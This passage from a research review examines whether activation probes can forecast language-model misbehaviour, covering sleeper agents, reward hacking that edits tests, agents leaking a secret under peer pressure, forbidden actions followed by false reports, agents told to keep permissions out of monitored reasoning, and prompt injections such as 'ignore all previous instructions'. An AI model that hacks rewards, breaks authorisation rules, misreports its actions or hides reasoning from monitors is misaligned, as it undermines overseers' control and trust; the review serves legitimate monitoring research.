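Haralambiev argues that the second version is harder to detect because it has no conflict between what it does and what it represents as helpful. A simpler possibility is that some of the decision to be hostile forms while the model writes its justification. The probe also raised false alarms on the harmless model 33 to 83 percent of the time, so its near-perfect figures for direct hostility are less impressive than they look.

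The two trained versions behaved almost identically, but the probe's results on them were very different. A high score on one planted fault is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another, even one that produces the same behaviour.

### A signal that rises before hacking becomes common

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. It often develops during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers can encourage reward hacking without showing the model examples of it, by leaving flaws in the grader for the model to find.

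The sleeper-agent probes read the model's activations before it produces any output. Two of the reward-hacking studies read them while the model writes, and a third forecasts the course of training instead of the outcome of a single task. No study found so far forecasts an individual hack before the model's first token.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three exploitable flaws. One flaw let the model return an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. The researchers used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether each solution worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

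Beigi and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's activations changed before hacking became common. They used this procedure:

1. Assemble a fixed set of programming problems, each with a candidate solution. Some solutions are honest, some are hacks and some simply fail.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training), ask the model about each solution. The questions cover whether it solves the problem, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it might pass those tests despite being wrong.
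3. Save the activation at the last token of each question, before the model answers.
4. Let the model answer, and have two other language models score the answer from 0 to 5 on each of the three topics.
5. At step 200 of training, compute a difference-of-means direction for each topic from the high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
6. Apply these directions unchanged to the activations from the other checkpoints.

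On held-out cases, the directions predicted high scores with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The next table shows when each signal appeared. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25 percent in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

| Topic | Signal in activations | Signal in the model's answers | Activation lead over sustained hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the solution is correct | step 22 | step 27 | 142 steps |
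| Whether limited tests would accept it | step 43 | step 47 | 121 steps |
| How it could exploit the tests | step 96 | step 103 | 68 steps |

The signals rise before hacking becomes common, but not necessarily before the first hack. In an example Beigi and colleagues use to illustrate the process, the model submits a hack at step 40, and its reasoning treats the solution as correct. By step 140, its reasoning states that the solution doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. The signal for exploitation comes at step 96, after at least one hack of this kind.

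The early warnings from activations were also identified in retrospect, using directions from step 200, when the model was already hacking often. To get a warning at step 22 of a new training run, an operator would need directions from an earlier run, and the paper reports no test of whether directions transfer between runs.

The earliest signal may have little to do with hacking. An answer that gives a clear verdict on the solution scores highly on correctness, even if the verdict is wrong. A model learning to judge code could show the same change while training on tests without flaws.

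### Knowing how to hack and going on to do it

Beigi and colleagues also tried to forecast the future hack rate, using the model's answers instead of its activations. Their measure is the share of the fixed hacks for which the model's answers score at least 4 on all three topics. It passed 0.35 at about step 124, which was 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The 0.35 cut-off is descriptive, but nearby values gave the same order of events.

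Any quantity that starts to rise before hacking does during training would seem to forecast it, so Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar current hack rates. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5 percent of the time but scored high on the new measure, and twenty steps later their hack rate was 37 percent. Others already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but scored low, and their later rate was only 25 percent. The measure therefore provides information beyond the current hack rate.

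However, a high score doesn't mean the model will hack if the reward changes. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40 percent, the researchers started using the complete tests to reward a copy of the model. Its hack rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but its score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training.

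The score therefore seems to measure whether the model can recognise and explain a hack. It helps forecast how quickly hacking will develop if the reward encourages it, but is little help in predicting what the model will do under a different reward. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between a model needing a tool and calling one.

Removing the three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy without a grader barely changed, going from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also led to fewer solutions that passed the flawed tests and partly satisfied the complete ones, and to more ordinary failures. The directions influence how the model responds to a grader in general, so removing them affects more than hacking.

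An operator could use such measurements to decide when to inspect a training run or repair a grader. The operator can't use them to predict which task the model will hack next, because each activation comes from a question about a solution someone else supplied.

### Identifying which model is writing

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) read activations while models were writing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B by training adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Examples of reward hacking made up 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the training data, and the rest was ordinary instructions.

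The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the last four layers, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features to distinguish the adapter trained only on hacking from the adapter trained only on ordinary instructions. The classifier gave a probability of hacking at each token, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over tokens and layers to score the whole response.

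With these labels, every token from the hacking adapter counts as hacking, even in an honest answer. The classifier could therefore succeed by recognising which adapter was running, without detecting what it was about to do. The score generally rose with the share of hacking data, as it would if the classifier recognised the effects of the training.

The timing differed between the model families. Wilhelm and colleagues asked the models to reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens and averaged the scores over blocks of 64 tokens:

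- In Llama, the score was high early in the reasoning and then fell.
- In Qwen, it rose towards the end.
- In Falcon, it rose late when the training data contained 5 or 10 percent hacking examples, and was more even with larger shares.

These patterns held across reasoning lengths. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret high scores early in a response as early signs of hacking. But an adapter changes the model's computation from the first token, so a classifier could detect the adapter immediately, even if the model had not yet begun to hack. To measure how far in advance the classifier detects a hack, the researchers would need to mark where the hack occurs in each response and compare responses from the same adapter with and without a hack.

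They do compare the scores with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. When the models answered without reasoning first, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for the adapters trained on at least some hacking data. Each score is an average over the entire answer, so it can't flag a hack before the answer is finished. An F1 in this range is also possible without distinguishing hacks from other answers. If 80 percent of the answers are hacks, labelling every answer a hack gives an F1 of 0.89.

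All three ordinary adapters have an F1 of exactly 1. If they produced no hacks and the monitor flagged none, F1 for detecting hacks would be undefined, so these scores may reflect a convention or a different positive class.

Asking the models to reason before answering often raised the scores of the Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5 or 10 percent hacking data. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify hacking. But the score is averaged over the reasoning when the model reasons and over the answer when it doesn't, so the two averages come from different kinds of text.

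### Following a single hack as it develops

Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem of recognising an adapter because all their main data come from one model, Qwen3-8B, with labels for individual runs. They prompted the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" rather than training it to hack. It had up to three turns to solve each problem, wrote up to 600 tokens per turn, and received the test results before trying again. It could edit the tests in one version of the task, but only its solution in the other.

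GPT-5.4 checked the finished files of most runs for shortcuts such as weakened tests or hard-coded outputs, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 97 percent of a sample of 305 runs. The researchers compared hacks only with honest runs of the same problem and averaged the AUROC over problems, so a probe could not raise its score by recognising which problems were easy to hack.

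Their main probe gives each token in the final turn a score and averages the eight highest. The researchers trained it on completed turns and then applied it to turns cut off at different points:

| Share of the final turn written | Editable tests | Fixed tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 | 0.794 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 | 0.833 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 | 0.917 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
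| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.982 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |

The figures at 10 percent come closest to an early forecast of an individual hack. But by then the model has completed any earlier turns and is, on average, about halfway through the run. If it weakened a test in the first turn, the activations in the last turn can reflect that.

Turn length may also help the probe. The researchers placed each cut-off at a percentage of the turn's final length, which isn't known while the model is still writing. A 10 percent cut-off falls after 30 tokens in a 300-token turn and after 60 in a 600-token turn, so the number of tokens read reveals the final length. On problems with editable tests, turns with hacks tended to be shorter, and length alone separated them from honest runs with an AUROC of about 0.78. On problems with fixed tests, length was much less useful, and the probe's score at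 10 percent was only 0.623. It isn't clear how much the probe relied on length, but placing every cut-off after the same number of tokens would remove this cue.

These early scores may understate what the activations contain, because the probe was trained only on completed turns. Kortukov and colleagues found that probes trained on finished answers forecast poorly during the reasoning. Training a separate probe on the first 50 tokens might give better forecasts.

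Once the turn is complete, the activations add little information beyond the text. A simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished files, such as changes to the tests and copied outputs, had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the probe. Adding the classifier's score to those of three activation probes raised the AUROC to 0.997. Jiang and colleagues didn't apply the text classifiers to unfinished turns, so their results can't show whether the activations reveal a coming hack before the partial text does. They state that their results do not establish that hacks can be detected before the action.

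The choice of label strongly affected how well the probes detected attempted hacks. Jiang and colleagues count an attempt as a hack even if it fails, for instance when the model weakens one test but another still fails. They also trained probes on labels that counted only successful hacks. On problems with editable tests, one such probe detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.303, so it usually ranked them below honest runs. The same type of probe trained on attempts scored 0.962. A gap remained (0.44 against 0.94) when the researchers used only problems with editable tests and equalised the number of hacks in the training data. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on the tests, so an operator who wants to know what the model will try should use labels for attempts.

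The main probe still worked when the prompt no longer encouraged shortcuts. For the 4,000 runs with fixed tests, the researchers kept the threshold that had given a 1 percent false-alarm rate on the main data. The probe caught 27 of the 37 hacks and flagged about four of the honest runs (0.1 percent). With editable tests, the model hacked about as often without the encouragement as with it. The probe caught 82 percent of the hacks that occurred without encouragement and flagged 3 percent of the honest runs. These figures are for finished turns, but they suggest that the probe does not simply detect the encouragement in the prompt.

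Jiang and colleagues also used their probes to penalise hacking during reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. Strong penalties reduced this to between 1 and 5 percent, and the probes continued to detect hacks as the model changed. A penalty based on a classifier of words and word pairs eventually failed, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. But the classifier that used the 22 features of the files remained accurate, so activation probes aren't the only detectors that can withstand this kind of training.

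Comparing runs of the same problem can't test a forecast made before the first token, because the activation at the end of the first prompt is the same in every run and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The forecast would instead have to predict how often the model hacks each problem. Jiang and colleagues' test data contain an average of 80 runs per problem with editable tests and about 200 with fixed ones, enough to estimate those rates. Researchers could then compare a probe on the first prompt with a forecaster that reads only the problem and its tests.

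## Agents in simulated workplaces

Each tool result or incoming message adds to an agent's context and leads to another call to the model. A probe can make a new forecast from the activations at the last prompt token of each call. By later calls, runs that began with the same prompt contain different text, and the probe can pick up those differences.

Several research teams have built mock workplaces to test such readings. The agent has an ordinary job, some tools and a rule to follow. Something then gives it a reason to break the rule, such as a colleague's request, an obstacle in its task or an instruction hidden in an email.

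### A colleague who keeps asking

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) puts two language-model agents in one workspace. The target agent has to read a configuration file and write a short status report. The file contains a secret, such as a software deployment token, and the operator forbids the target to copy it anywhere else. The other agent, the peer, needs the secret but can't open the file, so it asks for the secret in the team channel for up to 20 rounds.

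In one episode, the target reads the token in the first round and refuses to share it in the next four. In the fifth round it won't even confirm the token's first few characters. In the sixth, the peer describes the request as a standard handoff between two AI agents, and the target posts the token.

A call counts as a leak if the exact secret appears in its output, whether in a message, a reply or a file, so labeling requires no human or AI judge. Scoring starts only after the target has read the file, because otherwise a probe could score well by detecting that the target had opened it. Scoring stops at the first leak.

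The main target, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, leaked the secret in 66 of the 152 development episodes in which the peer asked for it. It never leaked the secret when the peer asked only about ordinary task details or when there was no peer. Raghav trained linear probes on the last-prompt activation of each call.

### Comparing calls from the same round

Leaks tend to happen in early rounds, and some scenarios produce more of them than others. A detector given only the scenario and the round number could therefore get a good AUROC without using any information about the particular call. To prevent this, Raghav compares each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round that didn't leak. He computes an AUROC for each combination of scenario and round, then averages them, weighting each by its number of leaking calls.

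If one group has three leaking calls and an AUROC of 0.9, and another has one leaking call and an AUROC of 0.5, the weighted average is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.8. A detector that uses only the scenario and round gives every call in a group the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The grouping can greatly change a result. Raghav also tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a transcript and returns the probability that the answer to a question is yes. With gpt-oss-20b as the target, Jev had an AUROC of 0.86 when all the calls were pooled, but 0.40 within groups, which is worse than chance. Jev's scores reflected whether the target was under pressure, which is when leaks happen. Every call within a group is under that pressure, so detecting it didn't help there.

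Calls in the same group still have different text because they come from separate conversations, in which the peer's arguments and the target's replies may differ. The comparison rules out the scenario and round as explanations for a high score, but a probe can still use anything else in the conversation.

### A forecast that works one call ahead at most

The next table shows how the results for Qwen3-32B depend on the lead. Raghav trained a separate probe for each question.

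| Question at each call | Episodes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak? | Test | 0.98 |
| Will this call leak? | Development | 0.96 |
| Will the next call leak? | Development | 0.75 |
| Will the target leak in this round or the next? | Development | 0.67 |
| Will the target ever leak? | Development | 0.53 |

The development figures are a harder test of transfer than the test figures, because Raghav trained each probe on five scenarios and evaluated it on the sixth. The test episodes were new runs of scenarios the probe had already seen in training, and they contained only 38 leaks.

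The probe is very accurate just before the leak but close to chance at forecasting whether an episode will ever end in one (95 percent interval 0.47 to 0.59). Even its score of 0.67 for predicting a leak in this round or the next overstates how far ahead it can forecast, because 66 of the 240 positive cases are the calls in which the leak occurs. In a related analysis that stopped scoring before the secret came out and defined a leak slightly differently, the probe scored 0.57 on development episodes, below Jev's 0.66, and 0.68 on test episodes.

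A low score long before the leak may not be due to a flaw in the probe, because the peer hasn't yet written its next messages and random sampling may still change the outcome.

The second target, gpt-oss-20b, reasons before it acts. It refused direct requests for the secret, so the peer asked it to copy a whole block of the configuration file into a handoff file. The last-prompt probe scored 0.91 on development episodes and 0.82 on test episodes. A probe that read the reasoning and kept the highest token score reached 0.93 and 0.91. However, the test set had only 26 leaking calls, and some may have been careless copying rather than giving in to the peer. One call before the leak, the last-prompt probe scored 0.62, mainly because it detected that the target had just read the protected file.

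### How much the words alone give away

Raghav trained a simple text classifier, which counts words and word pairs with the secret masked, on the same calls and labels as the probe. On the test episodes for Qwen3-32B, the classifier scored 0.96 and the probe 0.98, a difference within the margin of error. On the development episodes, the probe led by a small but statistically reliable 0.035 for Qwen3-32B and 0.043 for gpt-oss-20b.

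The Qwen3-32B classifier did this using only the latest message in the prompt, either text from the peer or a tool result. Much of the forecast therefore comes from that message. A rule that checked only whether the target had just read the protected file also scored well, but the probe scored higher.

Jev, which had no training on this task, scored 0.75 on the test episodes for Qwen3-32B, far below the probe and the word-counting classifier, which were both trained on it. Most of the gap between Jev and the probe comes from training on labelled examples. If Raghav had compared the probe only with Jev, that gap would have looked like evidence of information hidden in the activations.

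The probe also raises alarms about disclosures that the rule allows. When Raghav took saved calls that leaked the secret and changed the rule to permit sharing, the median change in the probe's score was zero. These calls still had the target's earlier refusals in their context, so the next test used new episodes. Right after the target had read the secret, between 97 and 100 percent of disclosures set off the alarm, whether or not the rule allowed them. At other times, 61 percent of forbidden disclosures and 33 percent of permitted ones set it off. The peer never had to press for a permitted disclosure, so this difference could be due to the peer's pressure instead of the rule. The probe is best understood as predicting that the target is about to reveal the secret, and an operator would still have to check whether the rule allows it.

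For the alarm, Raghav chose a threshold that flagged 5 percent of calls in development episodes where the peer never asked for the secret. On the Qwen3-32B test episodes with a requesting peer, this alarm:

- caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls, or 82 percent;
- was right in 24 percent of the calls it flagged;
- went off at least once in 59 percent of the episodes in which the target never leaked.

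The last figure is high because episodes without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls, and each call is another chance for a false alarm. A rate that high may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the call to a reviewer, but not if it shuts the agent down. With a stricter threshold that interrupted about one in twenty episodes without a leak, the probe caught 26 percent of the leaking episodes. When both flagged the same share of calls, the text classifier caught fewer leaks than the probe, even though their AUROCs were similar.

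This is a preprint by a single author, and its six scenarios come from one task template. The secrets are fixed strings, so a simple filter could find them in the output before anyone else saw it. A forecast would be more useful for paraphrased or encoded secrets, which Raghav didn't test.

### A user who insists on the wrong answer

Users can also get a model to drop a correct answer by pressing it over several turns. In the unpublished manuscript *Before the Model Caves*, Saraogi, Padia and colleagues (2026) read activations at every turn of such conversations to forecast whether the model would give in. Raghav describes the signal they found as weak and specific to each model.

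Model size may be part of the explanation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a search for a difference-of-means direction that separates giving in from holding firm on the same question. In two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the direction had AUROCs of 0.548 and 0.582, too low to pass a test the researchers had specified in advance. They then tried eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The direction became usable only above a certain model size and did not improve steadily as the models grew.

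### Two worlds that differ in one fact

In these experiments, the examples of refusing and giving in come from different conversations. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, controlled the situation more tightly by writing two versions of each task. Both have the same instructions, tools and random seed, but they differ in one fact that determines whether an important action is allowed.

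In one task, the agent has to bring a company's cloud costs below $5,000 a month, and stopping one cluster of machines would be enough. The cluster's record shows that another team has reserved it for a customer demonstration and that no one may stop it. In the authorised version of the task, the record permits stopping the cluster. The two versions are identical until the agent looks up the record, so no forecaster can tell them apart before then, and the forecasts up to that point were at chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51.

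The benchmark has 24 task templates in eight families, such as data exports, access grants and backups. The agents were four open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b. The mock environment records what the agent did and whether it was authorised, so the violation labels don't depend on a judge. In the main set of new episodes, the models took the forbidden action in 2 to 13 percent of cases after seeing the decisive fact.

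Fayyazi and colleagues used a linear probe, averaged its scores over five layers and compared cases only within the same model and task template. They read the activations at two main points:

1. At the last prompt token of the agent's first turn after it learns the decisive fact.
2. At the last token of a turn's reasoning, just before the agent writes its tool call.

Two forecasters that saw only text served as baselines for the probe. The first was a classifier trained on everything the agent had read and written. The second was a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning but had not been trained on the task. The table gives the AUROCs.

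| Moment and comparison | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Before the action, against the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the action, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the action, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Just after the agent learns the fact, its activations predict the violation weakly, though slightly better than either text method does. The difference is statistically significant but too small to be of much practical use. Two actions before the violation, while the agent is working out its plan, the text methods predict it better than the activations do.

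Just before the agent acts, forecasts from activations have become accurate, but so have forecasts from text. The probe and the trained classifier perform equally well within the margin of error. The language-model monitor evaluated only about a third of the cases, and it outperformed the probe by 0.022 on those.

The middle rows show that, at this point, a forecaster can distinguish a violation from the agent's other actions just by recognising which action comes next, which the agent's reasoning has usually settled. It can distinguish a violation from the authorised version of the same action just by finding the fact in the context that determines whether the action is authorised. The probe is better than the text methods at recognising the action but worse at finding the fact. A detector that combined them could score well without any deeper knowledge of the agent's intentions.

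Fayyazi and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the late forecast needs little computation. The probe needs about a hundred-millionth of the computation that the agent uses for its turn, while the language-model monitor needs between 4 and 64 times as much as the agent. An operator could therefore run the probe on every action and use the monitor only on the actions the probe flags. With a threshold chosen on development data, the probe flagged 84 to 98 percent of violations and 7 to 14 percent of the authorised versions of those actions, depending on the model. Acting on these flags also reduced violations.

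The probe also worked on families of tasks that weren't in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.81, which is well above chance but lower than the 0.94 for familiar families. Fayyazi and colleagues argue that it transferred because it detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, which all knowing violations have in common.

### Forecasting a false report

After a violation, the agent has to report to its user. In the cloud-cost task, a Muse agent stopped the reserved cluster, then asked for permission as if it hadn't yet acted. The request failed, and the agent's report described the stop as something it had not done. Fayyazi and colleagues tried to forecast such false reports from the last prompt token before the report begins. Another language model labelled the reports by comparing them with the log of what had happened. About 90 percent of the reports it labelled false were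 also false according to separate labels.

In a test the researchers specified in advance, using three of the models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.745. The next table compares the probe with the text methods on a different set of reports from all four models. In some episodes, the agent had instructions about its reasoning.

| Instruction to the agent | Reports (false ones) | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language-model monitor |
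|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 534 (101) | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| A monitor reads your reasoning | 47 (34) | 0.545 | 0.939 | 0.727 |
| Keep permissions out of your reasoning | 574 (75) | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

Activations have an advantage mainly in the last row, where the agent was told that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions and was instructed to write only about technical steps. In that case, the probe beat the language-model monitor by 0.157 (95 percent interval 0.007 to 0.283).

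The monitor's score was almost the same with and without the instruction. The gap opened because the probe did better, and it isn't clear why. The probe's lead over the trained text classifier is well within the margin of error. A version that combined several probes led that classifier by 0.093, but this comparison was unplanned and included only 32 false reports. Activations may well help when an agent hides its reasoning, but there is still little evidence that they reveal more than a trained text classifier can.

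A request for permission made after acting is also a warning sign of a false report, and a forecaster can see it in the log without reading activations. In 1,081 violations by three of the models, 70 percent of reports were false when the agent had made such a request, compared with 8 percent when it hadn't. Much of this difference comes from Muse, which often asked afterwards and misreported about 70 percent of its violations whether or not it had asked. Adjusted for the model and the task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely following a late request.

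### Detecting an injected instruction

The agents in that benchmark could work out that an action was forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make a forbidden action look like part of the job. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, tests agents against these attacks by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages they read while handling tasks such as banking or travel bookings.

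When Fayyazi and colleagues applied their probe to AgentDojo, it did not detect injections signed in the user's name. They explain that the agent treated these as genuine requests, so it didn't represent the resulting action as unauthorised. After they refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it distinguished runs in which the agent followed an injection from normal runs and from runs in which it read one without following it. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.98 on held-out cases. The refitted probe forecasts an action, because a run counts as positive only if the agent follows the injection.

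Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tried to detect exposure to prompt injections instead. They labelled a turn as positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whatever the agent did next. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the agent's response, in eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

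The probes trained on eight combinations of task type, attack and agent instructions, and the strictest test used new versions of all three. In that test, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test data, but the signal is clearly strong and transfers well.

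The probes detect that an agent has been exposed to an injection, but they don't predict whether it will obey. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections and kept the versions that succeeded. The probes still detected them almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B, so a model can encode the presence of an attack and follow it anyway. In the hardest AgentDojo settings, Qwen3-8B carried out the injected task in 47.2 percent of trials. A perfect exposure detector would flag every trial in those settings, whether or not the model carried out the injected task.

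The signal also seems to depend more on the text than on the particular agent. Dong and colleagues ran transcripts from other models through Qwen3-8B, and its probe detected injections about as well as the probes trained on the models that had produced the transcripts. A probe that depended on an agent's own upcoming decision should not transfer so easily, since the models differ greatly in how often they obey injections.

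Detecting exposure is still useful for defence. When the probe on Qwen3-8B fired, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions, which cut the attack success rate from 47.2 to 2.9 percent. Adding the warning at every turn gave a similar rate, 3.6 percent, but the model then completed only 54.3 percent of ordinary tasks instead of 69.1 percent.

### When the agent decides to obey

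Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, forecast the action itself, and also measured how much of it anyone could forecast. They worked with AgentDojo as follows:

1. Replay a recorded episode up to the point where the agent has just received the tool result with the injection.
2. Run the agent from there to the end several times, usually eight times without reasoning and four times with it.
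3. Record in which runs the agent took an action that served the attacker.
4. Compare how much the outcome varies between starting points with how much it varies between runs from the same starting point.

Only the differences between starting points can be forecast when the agent reads the injection. If p is the probability of obeying from a given starting point and m is its average over all of them, the share of the outcome already fixed at that moment is

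V = variance of p / (m × (1 − m))

Suppose the agent obeys in 90 percent of runs from one starting point and 10 percent from another, and the two are equally common. Then m is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each p is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance of p is 0.4² = 0.16 and V is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. If the agent always obeyed from one starting point and never from the other, V would be 1.

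For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so with reasoning, much of the outcome was still undecided when the agent read the injection. V also depended heavily on the model. Without reasoning, it was about 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.25 for SmolLM3-3B, so an early forecast that works for one agent may be impossible for another.

The drop in V also depended on the type of attack. With reasoning on, V fell by 0.25 in the banking tasks when the injection posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06, within the margin of error, when it told the agent to ignore all previous instructions. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that an injection posing as the user gives the agent two apparently legitimate requests to weigh, though they haven't tested this directly.

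They cut the agent's reasoning at several points and resampled from each to see when the rest of the outcome becomes fixed. In the banking tasks, 66 percent of the variation in outcomes was settled before the reasoning began. That share rose to 78 percent after 30 percent of the reasoning, 84 percent after half of it and 87 percent after 70 percent of it.

These measurements may help explain why Raghav could get such a high score from the end of the prompt. Raghav ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, and Jia and colleagues found that a related model's outcome was mostly fixed in advance under that condition. For gpt-oss-20b, which does reason, reading the reasoning predicted outcomes on the test episodes better than reading the prompt. The tasks and models differ, so this connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

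### Activations and text on identical starting points

Jia and colleagues also used a stricter test than Raghav did, comparing each run in which the agent obeyed with only those runs from the same starting point in which it didn't. A last-prompt probe must score 0.5 on this test, as it must on Jiang and colleagues' runs of a single problem.

Comparing runs from identical starting points shows whether a forecaster can predict what a particular run will do or only detects risky situations. GPT-4o read the first 30 percent of the reasoning in the banking tasks and scored 0.58 when all runs were pooled, but 0.52, close to chance, on runs from identical starting points. DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning switched on scored 0.76 pooled and 0.74 on identical starting points, so it was detecting something about the individual run.

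Before the experiments, Jia and colleagues predicted that activation probes would beat text classifiers during the first 20 percent of the reasoning. The prediction failed in all five settings. The probes' scores were between 0.07 below and 0.03 above those of a word-based classifier, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. The result was similar for readings taken before the reasoning began. Probes and text classifiers trained on other tasks scored between 0.64 and 0.80, and both fell short of the best possible scores, which were between 0.83 and 0.99.

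The methods still performed similarly further into the reasoning. Jia and colleagues estimated the best score any forecaster could reach from the reasoning so far. In six comparisons, the activation probe scored 0.07 below that estimate on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.09 below it when it read the reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.8 instead judged the tool calls from four simulated continuations, it scored 0.02 below the estimate. Simulating continuations takes much more computation, and it needs a safe copy of the environment if the simulated agent has to act over several turns.

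In one banking run, an injection told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had searched for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, but it had not mentioned a password or the injected text. It then changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations from that point. Every monitor that read the reasoning rated the risk near zero, while the judges that saw the simulated calls rated it near certain. Activations could help most in runs like this one, but an average over all runs can hide an advantage that exists only in a few. Testing probes separately on runs whose reasoning never mentions the injection would show whether they have an advantage there.

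## Changing the signal to see whether the action changes

A probe can forecast an action accurately from information that the model never uses, as Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment showed. Such a forecast can still serve as a warning, but it doesn't prove that the model has already decided, and editing the activations the probe reads may not prevent the action. Researchers usually use steering to test whether the model relies on the signal.

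### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

Training rewards a probe only for predicting well, so its weights can favour parts of the activation that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out when this happens for probes that predict a quantity, such as a year. They split the activations into directions that don't correlate with one another. The probe's weight on each direction is then

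weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of training cases, and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose the model uses direction A, which has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1. It does not use direction B, which has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance with the target of 0.001. Without a penalty, A gets a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 10. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction would then move it mostly along B, and the output would barely change. With λ/n set to 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01, and the same push would move the activation mostly along A.

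Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B. They trained probes to read a person's birth year from the activation at the last token of the name. They then copied the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction into the run for another person. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade of birth should have moved towards the first person's. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalised probe it was 7.1, and with a direction trained specifically to change the output it was 6.4.

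Testing on new cases doesn't always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the unpenalised probe was less accurate than the penalised one on people who weren't in its training data. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted new cases about ten times better than the penalised one, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Most probes that forecast actions predict a yes-or-no outcome, which this analysis doesn't cover, so it's unclear how many have the same fault.

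The formula also helps explain why researchers often steer with the difference of means instead of the probe's weights. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a yes-or-no target are proportional to the difference between the two groups' averages. The difference of means therefore gives the direction that the probe's weights approach under a very heavy penalty. It isn't necessarily the best choice, since the heaviest penalties in the Llama experiment did worse again.

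### Pushing a model towards or away from a tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues used this method to test whether their early signal for tool calls affects the call. They changed the activation h to

h' = h + αv, where v = average activation before a tool call − average activation before no tool call

Adding v once moves an activation from the no-call average to the call average, and subtracting it does the reverse. The strength α sets the size of the shift, and its sign sets the direction.

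They computed v from activations at the last prompt token and tested it on cases not used to compute it. They tried to suppress the tool call in 100 cases where the model normally made one, and to induce a call in another 100 where it normally didn't. The table shows the share of cases that flipped at the highest strength tested, with the models reasoning as usual.

| Model | Benchmark | Strength | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
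|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

(A breakdown elsewhere in the paper counts 45 suppressed calls in the first row, not 49.)

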